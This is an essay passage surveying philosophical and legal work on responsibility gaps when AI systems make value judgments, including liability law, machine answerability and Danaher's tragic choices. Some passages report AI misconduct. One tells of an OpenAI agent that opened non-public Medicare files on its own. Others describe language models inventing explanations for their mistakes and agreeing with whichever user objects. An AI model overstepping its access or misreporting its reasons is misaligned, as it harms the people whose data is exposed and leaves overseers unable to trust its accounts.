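Testers, interface designers, safety consultants, regulators and executives also have duties to guard against crashes, and many of them will have contributed to this one. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, which makes it impractical to hold everyone answerable but arbitrary and unjust to single out a few. Taking answerability avoids this problem, because someone who comes forward permits others to question her, so they do her no injustice by doing so.

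Suppose that 60 people contributed to a benefits system that wrongly refuses 300 claimants. If each of the 60 owed each claimant a separate answer, they would owe 18,000 answers. But the refusals come from one system, so the office could publish one explanation that covers most of them. It also wouldn't be arbitrary to question the manager before the other 59, since she chose the system and can change it. The dilemma is worse for something like a crash, where the particular circumstances matter and no single contributor may stand out.

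Strict moral answerability is less helpful with value judgments. The lorry driver can reasonably say "I did my best", since he was trying not to hit anyone. But when the benefits system refuses a claimant whose probability of qualifying is 0.2, nothing has malfunctioned, so she is not asking about bad luck. Kiener finds so many people answerable because his condition allows them to be answerable for something that does not reflect their judgment. It makes them answerable for the refusal even if none of them can defend the weight of 3 behind it.

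The condition also applies only where there is harm. Of 100 claimants at 0.2, about 20 qualify for the benefit, and the system harms them by refusing it. The other 80 are correctly refused, but the system gave all 100 the same benefit of the doubt, and any of them could reasonably ask why they did not get more.

Some critics will still object that no one is blamed. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it is not clear what blame would add, except where an inquiry found someone at fault. This seems right for accidents, but the benefits office case lacks a reason for the weight, and a promise to answer for harm does not provide one.

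### Parents and developers

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, also holds that people can have duties over a harm for which nobody is to blame, but bases those duties on their connection to whoever or whatever caused the harm. If a small child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner, other people expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, as well as correct the child. They expect this even though the parents did not pour the gravy and may have done nothing wrong. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger might, would seem not to have understood what being a parent involves.

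Goetze thinks developers have a similar connection to the systems they design, and calls it moral entanglement. Even when developers are not blameworthy for what a system does, they are ethically required to take responsibility for it. Kiener leaves people more room to decline responsibility. Goetze also sees an advantage in relying on norms that people already accept, even though they are vague, instead of introducing new ones. Moral entanglement also explains why developers may take some credit for the good their systems do.

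The comparison works best for a small team that built one system and still maintains it. It is less clear how far it extends to a contractor who cleaned some of the data for a month, or to an engineer who has since moved to another company.

Responsibility without fault can also direct a claimant to the wrong people. If a programming error caused her claim to be refused, the developers should apologise and fix it. But if the claim was refused because of a weight that the office asked for, or never looked at, the office should answer for it, since an apology from the developers would not justify the weight.

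### Sharing responsibility for medical AI

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) divides responsibility for medical AI between those who build a system and those who use it. In its example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI tool, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that it is benign. He has disagreed with the tool before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment comes too late. Without the tool, the radiologist would have trusted his own view.

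They identify four gaps that a tool of this kind can create, because nobody can see how it reaches its results.

| Gap | What may no longer be possible | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Knowing which patients the tool will misdiagnose, and preventing the harm | Developers and their companies |
| Corrective | Making sure that a known error does not happen again | Developers and their companies |
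| Explanatory | Telling a patient how the tool reached its result | Clinicians and hospitals |
| Retrospective accountability | Taking responsibility for harm that the tool has led to | Clinicians and hospitals |

On this view, nobody is to blame for what falls into these gaps, but people should take responsibility for it anyway because they chose the situation. The company sold the tool, and the hospital bought it, knowing that it would make errors nobody could explain. Their choice was reasonable, since without the tool patients would have remained exposed to human error and bias. But whoever accepts the benefits also accepts the gaps and should not disown them. Dividing the responsibility is meant to stop the whole burden from falling on whichever doctor happened to be on duty.

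Lang and colleagues borrow the term "forced supererogation" from Shlomo Cohen. Ordinarily a person can do something heroic, something merely acceptable or something wrong. In a forced case there is no merely acceptable option, so not doing the heroic thing is wrong, although nobody can blame the person for it. Lang and colleagues concede that this defies common sense.

Lang and colleagues suggest that the radiologist might tell the patient that he relied on a tool that rarely makes mistakes, that he gave false reassurance when he meant to spare the patient an invasive procedure, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty. The hospital might help with the costs, and the developers should keep studying the tool's errors and adjusting it. An apology could invite a lawsuit, but they reply that a more accurate tool should mean fewer errors to sue over.

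The explanatory gap is the hardest to fill by having someone accept responsibility. Lang and colleagues identify a gap where nobody is still able to do what clinicians ought to do. If nobody can explain why the tool classified the tumour as benign, a radiologist who volunteers to explain it still can't. He can explain only why he relied on the tool.

The doctor could also have judged for himself how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. Suppose the tool had put the chance of cancer at 4%, and he thought a missed cancer 50 times as bad. Counting an unnecessary biopsy as 1, the expected badness is 0.04 × 50 = 2 without a biopsy and 0.96 with one, so he could have accepted the tool's estimate and still recommended the biopsy. If he thought a missed cancer only 10 times as bad, the figures would be 0.4 and 0.96. He would then have been right not to recommend the biopsy, but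 he would owe the family an explanation of why he chose 10. The hospital would do better to ask for the probability than to prepare a good apology, because a label alone hides this choice.

### Working out the standard together

Most of these proposals concern what people should do after harm has happened. Buddeberg (2026) argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility also means acting in ways one can justify to everyone affected, and taking those people into account beforehand, whether or not they ever ask for reasons.

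Buddeberg builds on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young. Apel held that people who can discuss their problems share a responsibility for finding those problems, discussing them, and making sure that someone takes on the resulting tasks. Young studied exploitation in the clothing industry and thought that legal liability let too many people excuse themselves by pleading ignorance or pointing to their employer or market pressure. On her view, everyone who takes part in an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, in proportion to their power. This includes consumers, governments, and the workers themselves, who know the conditions best. Buddeberg sees similar conditions among the people who label data for AI systems in East Africa and South-East Asia.

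For the benefits office, shared responsibility might mean that, before the office buys a system, claimants, caseworkers and taxpayers discuss how many times worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. If they settled on five, people would have made the value judgment, and their reasons for it would exist before the first refusal. None of the earlier proposals guarantees this.

Responsibility shared by everybody can leave a refused claimant with nobody in particular to ask. Buddeberg's account has no fixed authority that people must answer to, and she thinks it realistic to assume that many people will follow their own interests. Apel's last requirement therefore matters most. A discussion that produces a figure of 5 does little for the claimant unless someone has the job of checking that the system follows it and explaining it to her.

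Buddeberg also doubts how much a supervisor can do if nobody understands why a system reached its result. The supervisor cannot justify the result and can at best explain why people decided to use the system. The same is true of anyone who takes on responsibility later, so people need to have reasons for the weight before they use the system.

### What the law secures

Liability law has long made people pay for harm that was not their fault. Goetze nevertheless thinks that strict liability "solves the wrong problem". It gives no guidance on how to treat the person who pays, and it includes nothing that corresponds to praise. It also varies between countries, and a country's law may be unjust. Still, somebody who has lost a month's rent may care more about getting the money back than about these objections.

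The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and if it fails to do so, they presume that the product was defective.

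The directive also deals with the kind of excuse Matthias described. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. So the maker of the robot pet that knocks over a child could not escape liability simply by showing that the pet had taught itself to gallop. In many cases the maker could still argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states may remove that defence.

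The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination by itself. A benefits claimant who is wrongly refused, or a job applicant rejected by a biased system, has to rely on other laws.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 draft directive on AI liability, might have helped such people. It concerned claims based on fault, and in some cases it would have let courts presume that a company's failure to meet a duty of care had caused what its AI system did. Buddeberg notes that the proposal was withdrawn in 2025, so claims based on fault still fall under each country's law, where a claimant may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system she cannot inspect.

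California has taken a narrower approach. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was not foreseeable. In Matthias's lift example, the manufacturer could not defend itself in a Californian court by blaming the lift, but it could still make its main argument, that nobody at the factory could have foreseen the wait. The law therefore removes one way of shifting responsibility onto the machine, but it does not make anyone who took proper care liable.

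A Canadian company had tried something similar in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it thought amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

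Moffatt won by showing that Air Canada had been careless, so he needed no special rule for AI. He got his money but little explanation, as Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. People at the airline had clearly made the value judgment that travellers could not claim the fare afterwards, and the chatbot had only misreported it.

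An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and in October 2026 the company answered for this at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. A hearing can require a company to explain itself in public, which is close to what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call public accountability. But it does not award compensation, and the questioners are not usually the people whose records are at stake.

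If nobody at a company told an agent to open such files, its representatives cannot present the reason for opening them as their own. But they can be asked about decisions that people did make, such as which websites an agent may visit, when it must stop and ask, and how much risk of intrusion is acceptable for a more useful product. The last is a value judgment about other people's privacy. A company that has never considered how much risk is acceptable cannot answer that question, even if it can describe the incident in detail.

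### Rules that apply before the harm

*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2025) separates responsibility practices from accountability frameworks. Responsibility practices are the everyday ways people praise and blame each other, and they vary by setting. Accountability frameworks are systems of rules that an institution uses to encourage or punish particular behaviour. The paper argues that these frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary praise and blame cannot, so organisations often have good moral reasons to build them into their internal rules.

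At the radiologist's hospital, for example, whether his colleagues blame him will depend on how well they know him and how sorry he seems. The hospital could adopt a rule that it must write a report on every cancer the tool misses, whether or not anybody was at fault, and send it to the patient's family. The family would then not depend on a doctor being willing to apologise.

A framework can also apply before any harm occurs. A benefits office could require a named official to record how much weight a decision system gives to a wrongful refusal, and why she accepts that weight, before staff switch the system on. The official might write that a wrongful refusal counts 5 times as much as a wrongful payment, because a refused family may lose its home, while the office can often recover an overpayment. The system could still refuse a claimant, but she could then dispute the official's recorded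 reasons, which neither liability law nor an apology would have given her.

Such rules need enforcement. Goetze observes that professional associations in computing rarely discipline their members, and that an expelled member can keep working in the field, unlike a doctor who is struck off. A public office can enforce them better because it can refuse to run a system that lacks the record.

Enforcement can also encourage the official to copy the supplier's figure and its justification without thinking about either, if the office checks only that the form is complete. The office could then point to the form when claimants complained, much as the organisations that Rubel and colleagues describe use a technology to forestall demands for an account. A claimant could test the record by asking the official why she had chosen 5 and not 3. If she had copied the figure, she could only repeat the supplier's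 justification.

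## Whether an AI system could answer for its own decisions

Premise 2 says that an AI system cannot be answerable for a value judgment. If that is wrong, an AI system could make such judgments without leaving a responsibility gap, because it would answer for them itself. A language model attached to the benefits system could recite the supplier's reasons for the 5 as well as the official could, and might argue for them better.

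### Companies and states

People already hold some nonhuman entities responsible. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, notes that economists explain a firm's behavior by its goals and beliefs, and that international relations theorists do the same for states. He takes this as provisional evidence that such groups really are agents, meaning that they represent how things are and how they would like them to be, and can act on both. He suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic.

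His earlier chapter *Group Responsibility* (2019) argues that a company's responsibility does not reduce to that of its members. For example, an inquiry into the Zeebrugge ferry disaster found sloppiness from top to bottom of the company, but the legal proceedings focused on individuals, and nobody bore a share of responsibility that seemed to match the deaths. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap.

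However, wanting to close a responsibility gap does not show that something can be responsible. List notes that a hurricane may do enormous damage for which few people are responsible, and nobody concludes that the hurricane is to blame. He sets three conditions for responsibility.

| Condition | What it requires | Who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Judging choices as right or wrong and acting on those judgments | Animals, which have goals but make no such judgments |
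| Knowledge | Having, or being able to get, the information needed to judge the choice | Someone who has been kept in ignorance |
| Control | Being able to choose between the options | Someone acting under an overwhelming compulsion |

Well-run companies can meet the first condition because they have ethics committees and compliance departments. Outsiders can challenge their conduct with moral reasons and get reasons back. List saw no obstacle in principle to a machine doing the same, but conceded in 2021 that existing systems did not. Engineers could write moral rules into a system, which makes it easier to check but requires them to codify morality, or they could train it on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture more of human judgment but is harder to verify. Many people now use language models that discuss right and wrong and revise their replies when a user objects,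 so the first condition seems closer to being met than it did in 2021, although a system that produces moral arguments may not be making moral judgments.

List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes on responsibility for it. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that this could keep useful medical tools from patients, even though regulators can monitor such tools and withdraw them. It also doubts that an AI system could have a suitable representative. A company consists of its members, and some of them agree to answer for it when they take up their posts, but nobody has that relation to an AI system.

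The same difference weakens the analogy as an argument against premise 2. When a claimant challenges a company, a person replies, and the claimant may persuade them. List considers the worry that groups respond to reasons only because their members do, and says it matters only whether the group responds, not how. He has a point, since no member of the hiring panel that voted criterion by criterion could have defended the panel's choice as her own, but companies still show only that something made of people can be responsible.

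### Suing the machine

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community assigns because doing so solves a problem, and sets aside the question of what an AI system really is. A community can assign some of these rights and duties without the others, so it might let people sue an AI system without giving the system a vote or deciding that it is conscious.

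Leibo and colleagues use the law of the sea as a precedent. A ship can do great harm while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so courts in many countries can arrest the ship itself and hear a claim against it. If no owner comes forward to pay, the court can sell the ship or its cargo. Leibo and colleagues apply this to a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner has died. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or shut down its software. The agent would need a stable identity, such as an official registration, so that claimants could tell which system they were suing.

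This is a sensible way to make an ownerless agent pay, but the ship cannot explain the collision. Treating an AI system this way would provide liability and some means of sanction, but it would not answer the claimant's question about the weight. It also suits the benefits office badly, because she can already sue people there. Making the system a separate legal person might help them avoid her claim, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

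### Travis and Tesber

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that current or near-future machines can be responsible. They imagine Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. He can't steer round the man, and turning back would take time. Nobody is watching, so he drives over him. Tesber, a self-driving taxi whose main goal is profit, does the same in the same situation. Altehenger and colleagues argue that if Travis is to blame because he is indifferent to the man's life, so is Tesber.

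Altehenger and colleagues rely on Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that an agent is blameworthy when its lack of a desire for something good, such as not killing people, explains what it did. They therefore have to show that a machine can have desires. On one common view, to desire something is to tend to do whatever seems likely to bring it about, and Tesber tends to do whatever it calculates will raise profit. On another, to desire something is to have a learning system that reinforces whatever led to it, which is roughly how reinforcement learning works. Only the view that ties desire to feeling makes it doubtful that a machine could have desires, and they think even that view does not rule it out.

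They also have to show that the missing desire explains the death. A lack of rain can explain a failed harvest. Aliens bringing eternal life to Earth would also have saved the crops, but their failure to do so cannot explain the loss. The difference is that rain could easily have come. Engineers could easily have given Tesber a desire not to kill, so the lack of that desire counts as an explanation of the death.

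Oddly, this last step leaves the taxi open to blame but not a dog. A dog also lacks any sophisticated desire not to kill people, but its biology puts such a desire out of reach, so the lack does not explain what the dog does. The taxi is open to blame partly because an engineer could have built it differently, which looks like a reason to question the engineer as well.

Altehenger and colleagues claim only attributability for machines. They leave open whether Tesber deserves punishment or owes anybody a justification. They think calling its conduct ruthless can still be worthwhile, because doing so is a form of protest, shows the speaker's values, and can start a discussion with others. If they are right, the weight of 3 in the benefits system may be attributable to the system itself, and premise 3 matters less for that sense of responsibility. A refused claimant could fairly call the system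 callous, but she would still not have been given a reason for the weight of 3.

### Stating a reason and answering for it

Kropf (2026), in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, argues that machines can be answerable to a limited degree. In his example, a care-home robot reveals private information about a resident named Tom during a group discussion. This harms Tom just as it would if another resident had done it, so Kropf thinks Tom may properly demand an explanation from the robot. The robot did not intend to embarrass him, but people may also demand an explanation from a nurse who bumps into them by accident. Kropf counts the programmed priorities and learned patterns that guided the robot's choice as the functional equivalent of reasons. He does not think the robot is accountable, since it feels no remorse and cannot meaningfully accept a sanction.

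Kropf sets a higher standard for a good answer, which must show regard for moral standards and also be sincere. He concludes that robots cannot yet give sincere answers. At most, they can offer an explanation that reliably reflects the process behind the action.

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant observe in *Find the Gap* that language models often make up an explanation when someone challenges a mistake. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence of why a system decided as it did.

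An office can test whether its system's explanations give the real reasons for its decisions. Suppose the system refuses 200 claimants, citing incomplete evidence of income each time. Staff add the missing evidence and rerun the files, and the system now pays 30 of the claimants. They then go back to the original files, delete any mention of a recent change of address, and rerun them, and the system pays 140. For most of these claimants, the refusal depended on the change of address rather than the stated reason. Nobody can rerun a caseworker's decision like this, so the office could hold the system to a stricter test than its staff.

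A system that passed would give accurate explanations, but a claimant also wants to know whether the refusal was justified, and she may object. Suppose she argues that the system gives too little weight to the loss of a home, and it produces a reply agreeing with her. If the model is frozen and keeps no notes, it will treat the next claimant as it treated her. The same system might also agree with a taxpayer who thinks it gives that loss too much weight. Its replies would then not show what its view is, or whether it has one. Shoemaker's test for answerability requires an explanation of why one option was better than the alternative, and a system that will defend either option has not met it.

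### Punishment without suffering

Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer punishment concerns accountability. He accepts that an advanced machine might have desires, and that people could frustrate them by confining or destroying it. But he counts this as punishment only if the machine would suffer in a way that would trouble us if it turned out to be innocent. If engineers built machines that could suffer in this way, sending them to war would expose new victims to harm, when the point of using machines was to keep soldiers out of danger.

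Zac Cogley's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, describes future military robots that could tell right from wrong within a limited field and respond to criticism. They would have what he calls "machine guilt", a state that need not be painful but records the wrong and its seriousness and makes the robot revise how it evaluates such actions. People could then disable or destroy a robot to condemn what it had done. Cogley accepts that this is not strictly punishment, because punishment has to harm someone, but he thinks it could still deter, teach and restore trust. If the only thing missing is the pleasure of hurting a wrongdoer, he thinks we should question that pleasure instead of the robots.

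In one experiment he cites, a robot called Robovie judged a game and wrongly told players that they had lost. 65% of the players held it accountable to some degree, while none held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the result shows how readily people blame a robot, even one that made no decision.

Cogley also admits that engineers might design a robot to correct itself as soon as someone told it that it had done wrong. Destroying the robot would then add nothing to its moral education, and any good the punishment did would come from its effect on others. Cogley thinks the punishment could show enemies that their lives matter, but that message would come from the people who built and punished the robot.

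None of this settles premise 2, which concerns answerability. Champagne and Tonkens argue that robots cannot be answerable because they cannot feel pain, and Kropf criticises them for this. A system that cannot suffer may be unable to deserve punishment, but that does not obviously prevent it from justifying a weight of 5.

### Having something at stake

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant make a different case against machine responsibility. They think the usual focus on knowledge and control is misplaced, because people often lack both. Psychologists have reported that hunger, tiredness and stereotypes affect people's decisions without their noticing, although researchers dispute how reliable and important some of these effects are. People also make up reasons when asked to explain their decisions. We hold each other responsible anyway, and the paper defends this practice by its effects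 over time, arguing that acting responsibly is a skill, like mountain biking, that people keep up partly through others' reactions to what they do.

Those reactions have to reach someone who can be moved by them. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a clinician whose wrong diagnosis leaves a patient permanently disabled. She can't say why she missed the right one, but she and the patient both know that she must answer for it. Her patient's distress may make her more careful, or quicker to ask a colleague. Next they imagine that an autonomous system makes the same mistake. A medical professional on a team of engineers and data scientists only checks samples of its results. The patient doesn't know whom to confront, and no one on the team has a clear duty to face him. Finally, they suppose that a single doctor invented, built and deployed the system. She may understand the error no better than the team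 did, but it is clear that she must answer for it.

Nobody can explain the error in either of the last two cases, so ignorance cannot be what separates them. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the difference is mutual vulnerability. The patient depends on the clinician's care, and the clinician is exposed to the patient's anger, her own shame and the loss of her reputation. A machine has nothing comparable at stake. Engineers can improve its behaviour, but Vallor and Vierkant deny that this makes it responsible, just as steering an asteroid away from Earth would not make the asteroid responsible.

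Facing someone's anger is not enough to make one answerable for a decision either. They describe an airline employee dealing with a passenger stranded by automated systems. She can see his anger and may be upset by it, but she did not cause the problem and cannot fix it. Both know that blaming her would be unfair.

Their argument is most persuasive for personal harm, as in the clinic, and less persuasive for general value judgments. A judge with a secure job may never meet the people her ruling affects, but her written reasons can still justify it to them. Vallor and Vierkant could point out that she can still feel shame, but a reader can assess her reasons without knowing whether she does. Vulnerability helps explain why people who answer for their conduct often improve and why those they have harmed may come to trust them again, but it does less to explain what makes a justification good.

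### If a machine became answerable

Suppose a future benefits system met List's conditions. Its stated reasons held up when the files were rerun, it defended its weights against bad objections, and it changed how it treated everyone in response to a good one. By Himmelreich's definition, it would not be a "merely minimal agent", so its decisions could not create a responsibility gap. Premise 2 would be false for that system, and premises 1 to 3 would no longer show that anything was missing when it decided. Claimants might be better off in one respect, because the system could discuss each of 300 wrongful refusals individually, which a manager would hardly have time to do.

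Anyone who still wanted people to choose the weight would need a different argument, perhaps one about authority. A foreign official might defend a weight of 5 better than anyone in the claimant's own legislature, but that would not entitle her to impose it on citizens who did not choose her and cannot remove her. The same would be true of a machine that could answer for its decisions. This argument is strongest for public decisions, and it would not rule out Susan's company letting such a machine choose whom to hire.

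Even if an AI system could answer for its own decisions, the people who design, authorise or knowingly operate it could, on List's account, still be responsible for their own part in what it does. If the benefits manager installed the system, a refused claimant could ask her why she had trusted it with the decision.

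## The view that some responsibility gaps are harmless or good

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that being responsible for certain decisions harms the people who make them, and that a machine could spare them this harm. He is questioning the view that it would be bad if nobody could answer for a machine's decision, which most of the writers discussed so far share even when they disagree about whether this ever happens. Danaher himself had earlier worried that robots would leave people with nobody to punish.

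### Tragic choices

A doctor has two patients, aged 80 and 50, and can save only one. She has a duty to both, so she must fail one of them. Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral obligations or values conflict in a way that no decision can reconcile. One has to give way, which leaves a moral "taint" on the decision.

Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so the doctor has no duty to save both patients. Another is that the doctor's duty depends on the consequences, so if the younger patient would gain 25 years of good health and the older one 5, the doctor's only real duty is to the younger.

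Danaher replies with Bernard Williams's view that a duty that gives way is more like an unfulfilled desire than a disproved belief. A man who thinks he married on a Friday drops the belief completely when a calendar shows that the date was a Saturday. But a man who wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, may still wish he had seen New York. On Williams's view, the doctor who saves the younger patient will likewise still feel that she failed the older one.

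Danaher thinks such conflicts are common. Following the philosopher Lisa Tessman, he argues that people care about many things, such as freedom and equality, that cannot be measured on a single scale. He also argues that each person is unique, so saving one does not make up for losing another. He accepts that both claims are open to dispute, and says it may be enough that people are unsure. But if the younger patient did have the stronger claim, colleagues could truthfully tell the doctor so, which might relieve some of her distress without any machine.

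He describes three ways of coping, each with its own costs.

| Response | What the doctor might do | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | Tell herself that the older patient had no real claim | Less distress, and no paralysis | She avoids the truth, and the illusion may collapse |
| Delegation | Let someone else choose | The burden passes to someone better able to bear it | It may crush the few who take it on, and her own moral judgment may weaken |
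| Responsibilisation | Choose, and accept that she failed someone | She faces the truth and develops as a moral agent | Guilt, and the risk that others blame her unfairly |

In Danaher's view, an advantage of delegating a choice to a machine is that the machine feels no distress. But delegating relieves people of that distress only if they accept a responsibility gap. A doctor who had to answer for the machine's choice would still carry the burden. Her relief comes largely from everyone agreeing beforehand that the choice is not hers to make.

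Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices. He would delegate them only to a system that people have good reason to think is reliable and can handle the moral trade-off, and not so often that people lose the ability to judge for themselves. He also assumes that the system cannot suffer.

His example of people who suffer from doing a hard job for others is Facebook's content moderators, who look at disturbing posts so that other users don't have to. The law scholar Rebecca Crootof (2022) extends the point to drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage in *The Argument for Not Closing Accountability Gaps*, her review of the paper. She still expects to argue for closing gaps, though with more nuance. The moderators are a doubtful example because much of their distress comes from what they see. Software could look at the posts while the company's managers remained answerable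 for the rules about what to remove, which would protect the moderators without creating a gap.

### Danaher's replies to four criticisms

The simplest criticism is that tossing a coin would work as well as using a machine. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, drawing lots treats them equally and requires no view about whose life matters more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes right, and notes that machines can run large ones. But he replies that when a government divides money among hospitals with unequal claims, people want some attempt to weigh those claims. This reply is reasonable, but it means that his argument depends most on machines that make value judgments, and people will want to know the reasons for those judgments.

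Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating a decision does not reduce anyone's responsibility for it. He thinks hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher gives three reasons for disagreeing. A decision to delegate can be blameless even if the decision that follows is not, as when two farmers who both claim a field ask an arbitrator to divide it. People who understand that a choice was tragic should also be slow to blame someone for delegating it. Finally, he doubts that anybody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice.

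The last of these reasons weakens Danaher's own thesis. By Himmelreich's test, a machine leaves a responsibility gap only if a human would have been responsible in its place. If the doctor should not be responsible for choosing between her patients, a machine that chooses for her leaves no gap, and Danaher would then be defending the use of machines where responsibility was never appropriate. The comparison with the arbitrator has a different weakness, because the farmers can ask her why she drew the boundary where she did.

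Another objection is that companies could use the argument for agency laundering. Rubel and colleagues describe how Facebook, whose automated system had helped advertisers target anti-Semites, denied responsibility by pointing to the system's complexity. Danaher replies that nothing is laundered if nobody ought to have been responsible. He also wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it is really tragic and whether the benefits justify the loss of human agency. Facebook would fail this test, because refusing to help advertisers find anti-Semites is not a tragic choice. Social insurance funds could compensate people who suffer unexpected harm.

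The last criticism is that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave falsely high reoffending scores to black defendants more often than to white ones. The debate that followed showed that several reasonable standards of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B will reoffend. In each group, a tool gives high scores to 60% of the future reoffenders, and 75% of the people with high scores reoffend.

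| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders with high scores | 300 of 500 | 120 of 200 |
| All people with high scores | 400 | 160 |
| Others who wrongly get high scores | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in each. But people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high score. Better prediction would reduce the conflict between these three kinds of equality, but until the tool is perfect its designers have to give up one of them. Some defenders of algorithms welcome this because designers have to make such compromises explicit, while a human judge can leave them vague.

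Danaher concedes that machines can have this effect, but says designers can also build systems that balance many considerations without showing how. He thinks this opacity may be an advantage in tragic cases.

This is hard to reconcile with his condition that people delegate only to a system they trust to handle the trade-off. A hospital could test the system on invented cases, as the benefits office could. If the managers do not test it, they have little reason to trust it. If they test it, find that it always saves the younger patient when the age difference is more than ten years, and switch it on anyway, the older patient's family can ask them to defend that policy.

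### Sparing people from doing wrong

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring also think there is a reason to welcome gaps, one that does not depend on dilemmas or distress. They return to the government that must choose between officials and an AI system to decide claims for financial aid, and assume that both would make the same number and kinds of errors. If officials decide, people will lose money they are owed, and some official will also be responsible for wrongdoing. Munch and colleagues think this responsibility is bad for the official and therefore gives the government some reason to choose the AI system.

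Munch and colleagues follow the philosopher Victor Tadros in distinguishing two ways in which wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer. It has consequences, such as blame, dismissal or a guilty conscience. They think it also makes a person's life worse in itself, even if nobody ever finds out. To support the second claim, they ask the reader to imagine being the parent of Anna, who is in hospital after a fight with Dora. One of them attacked the other, who acted in permissible self-defence, and both have the same injuries. Most parents would hope that Anna was not the attacker. Munch and colleagues think parents would still hope so if the security footage was lost and neither woman could remember the fight, so that nobody could ever be punished. They think parents would hope so even if both women had died and Anna's character could cause her no more trouble.

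The example suggests that people care about more than punishment. But Anna's parents may be hoping that she was not the kind of person who attacks others, and a machine that took over her decisions would not change what kind of person she was. The same doubt applies to another of their examples, in which two recruiters, Smith and Jones, reject black applicants out of racism and feel no guilt. Munch and colleagues say that replacing them with an AI system would be good for Smith and Jones too, since they would no longer be responsible for these wrongs. A fair system would be better for the applicants, but Smith and Jones would be just as racist as before.

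Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one reason among others. They accept that it may be better on balance to avoid gaps in most real cases, because identifying who is responsible helps people punish wrongdoing, prevent further errors, compensate victims and explain to them what happened. They consider the reply that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so their suffering should not count. Even if that is true, an official whose files were misleading might suffer much more than she deserved.

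Another objection is that making the right decision is good for the official, so automation also takes away something valuable. Munch and colleagues answer with a calculation that assigns +10 to the person who makes a right decision and −10 to the person who makes a wrong one. If officials are right in only 4 of 10 cases, the average is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 per decision. A machine scores 0, because nobody is responsible for its decisions, so the machine is preferable.

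This result depends on the officials being wrong most of the time. If they are right in 95% of cases, the average is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = +9, and the calculation favours the officials. The average would be negative only if a wrong decision were more than 19 times as bad for an official as a right one is good. Munch and colleagues think that wrong decisions count for more. They point out that a recruiter would rather judge two applications correctly than judge three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice, although both add up to +20. But that preference comes largely from the prejudice. If the fourth rejection was an honest mistake that anyone might have made, the recruiter has much less reason to prefer judging only two applications.

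The argument may also apply too broadly. Surgeons, judges and teachers can all do serious wrong, so there would be a reason to replace each of them as soon as a machine could do the job equally well. The reason would be strongest for the gravest decisions, where most people want a human to be responsible. Munch and colleagues consider an objection doctors might raise, that nobody should take away their work for their own good. They reply that if a hospital automated for some other reason, such as speed, the responsibility gap would be an additional benefit. This modest claim does not commit them to replacing every doctor. But a reason that applies to every risky job gives little guidance about which jobs to automate.

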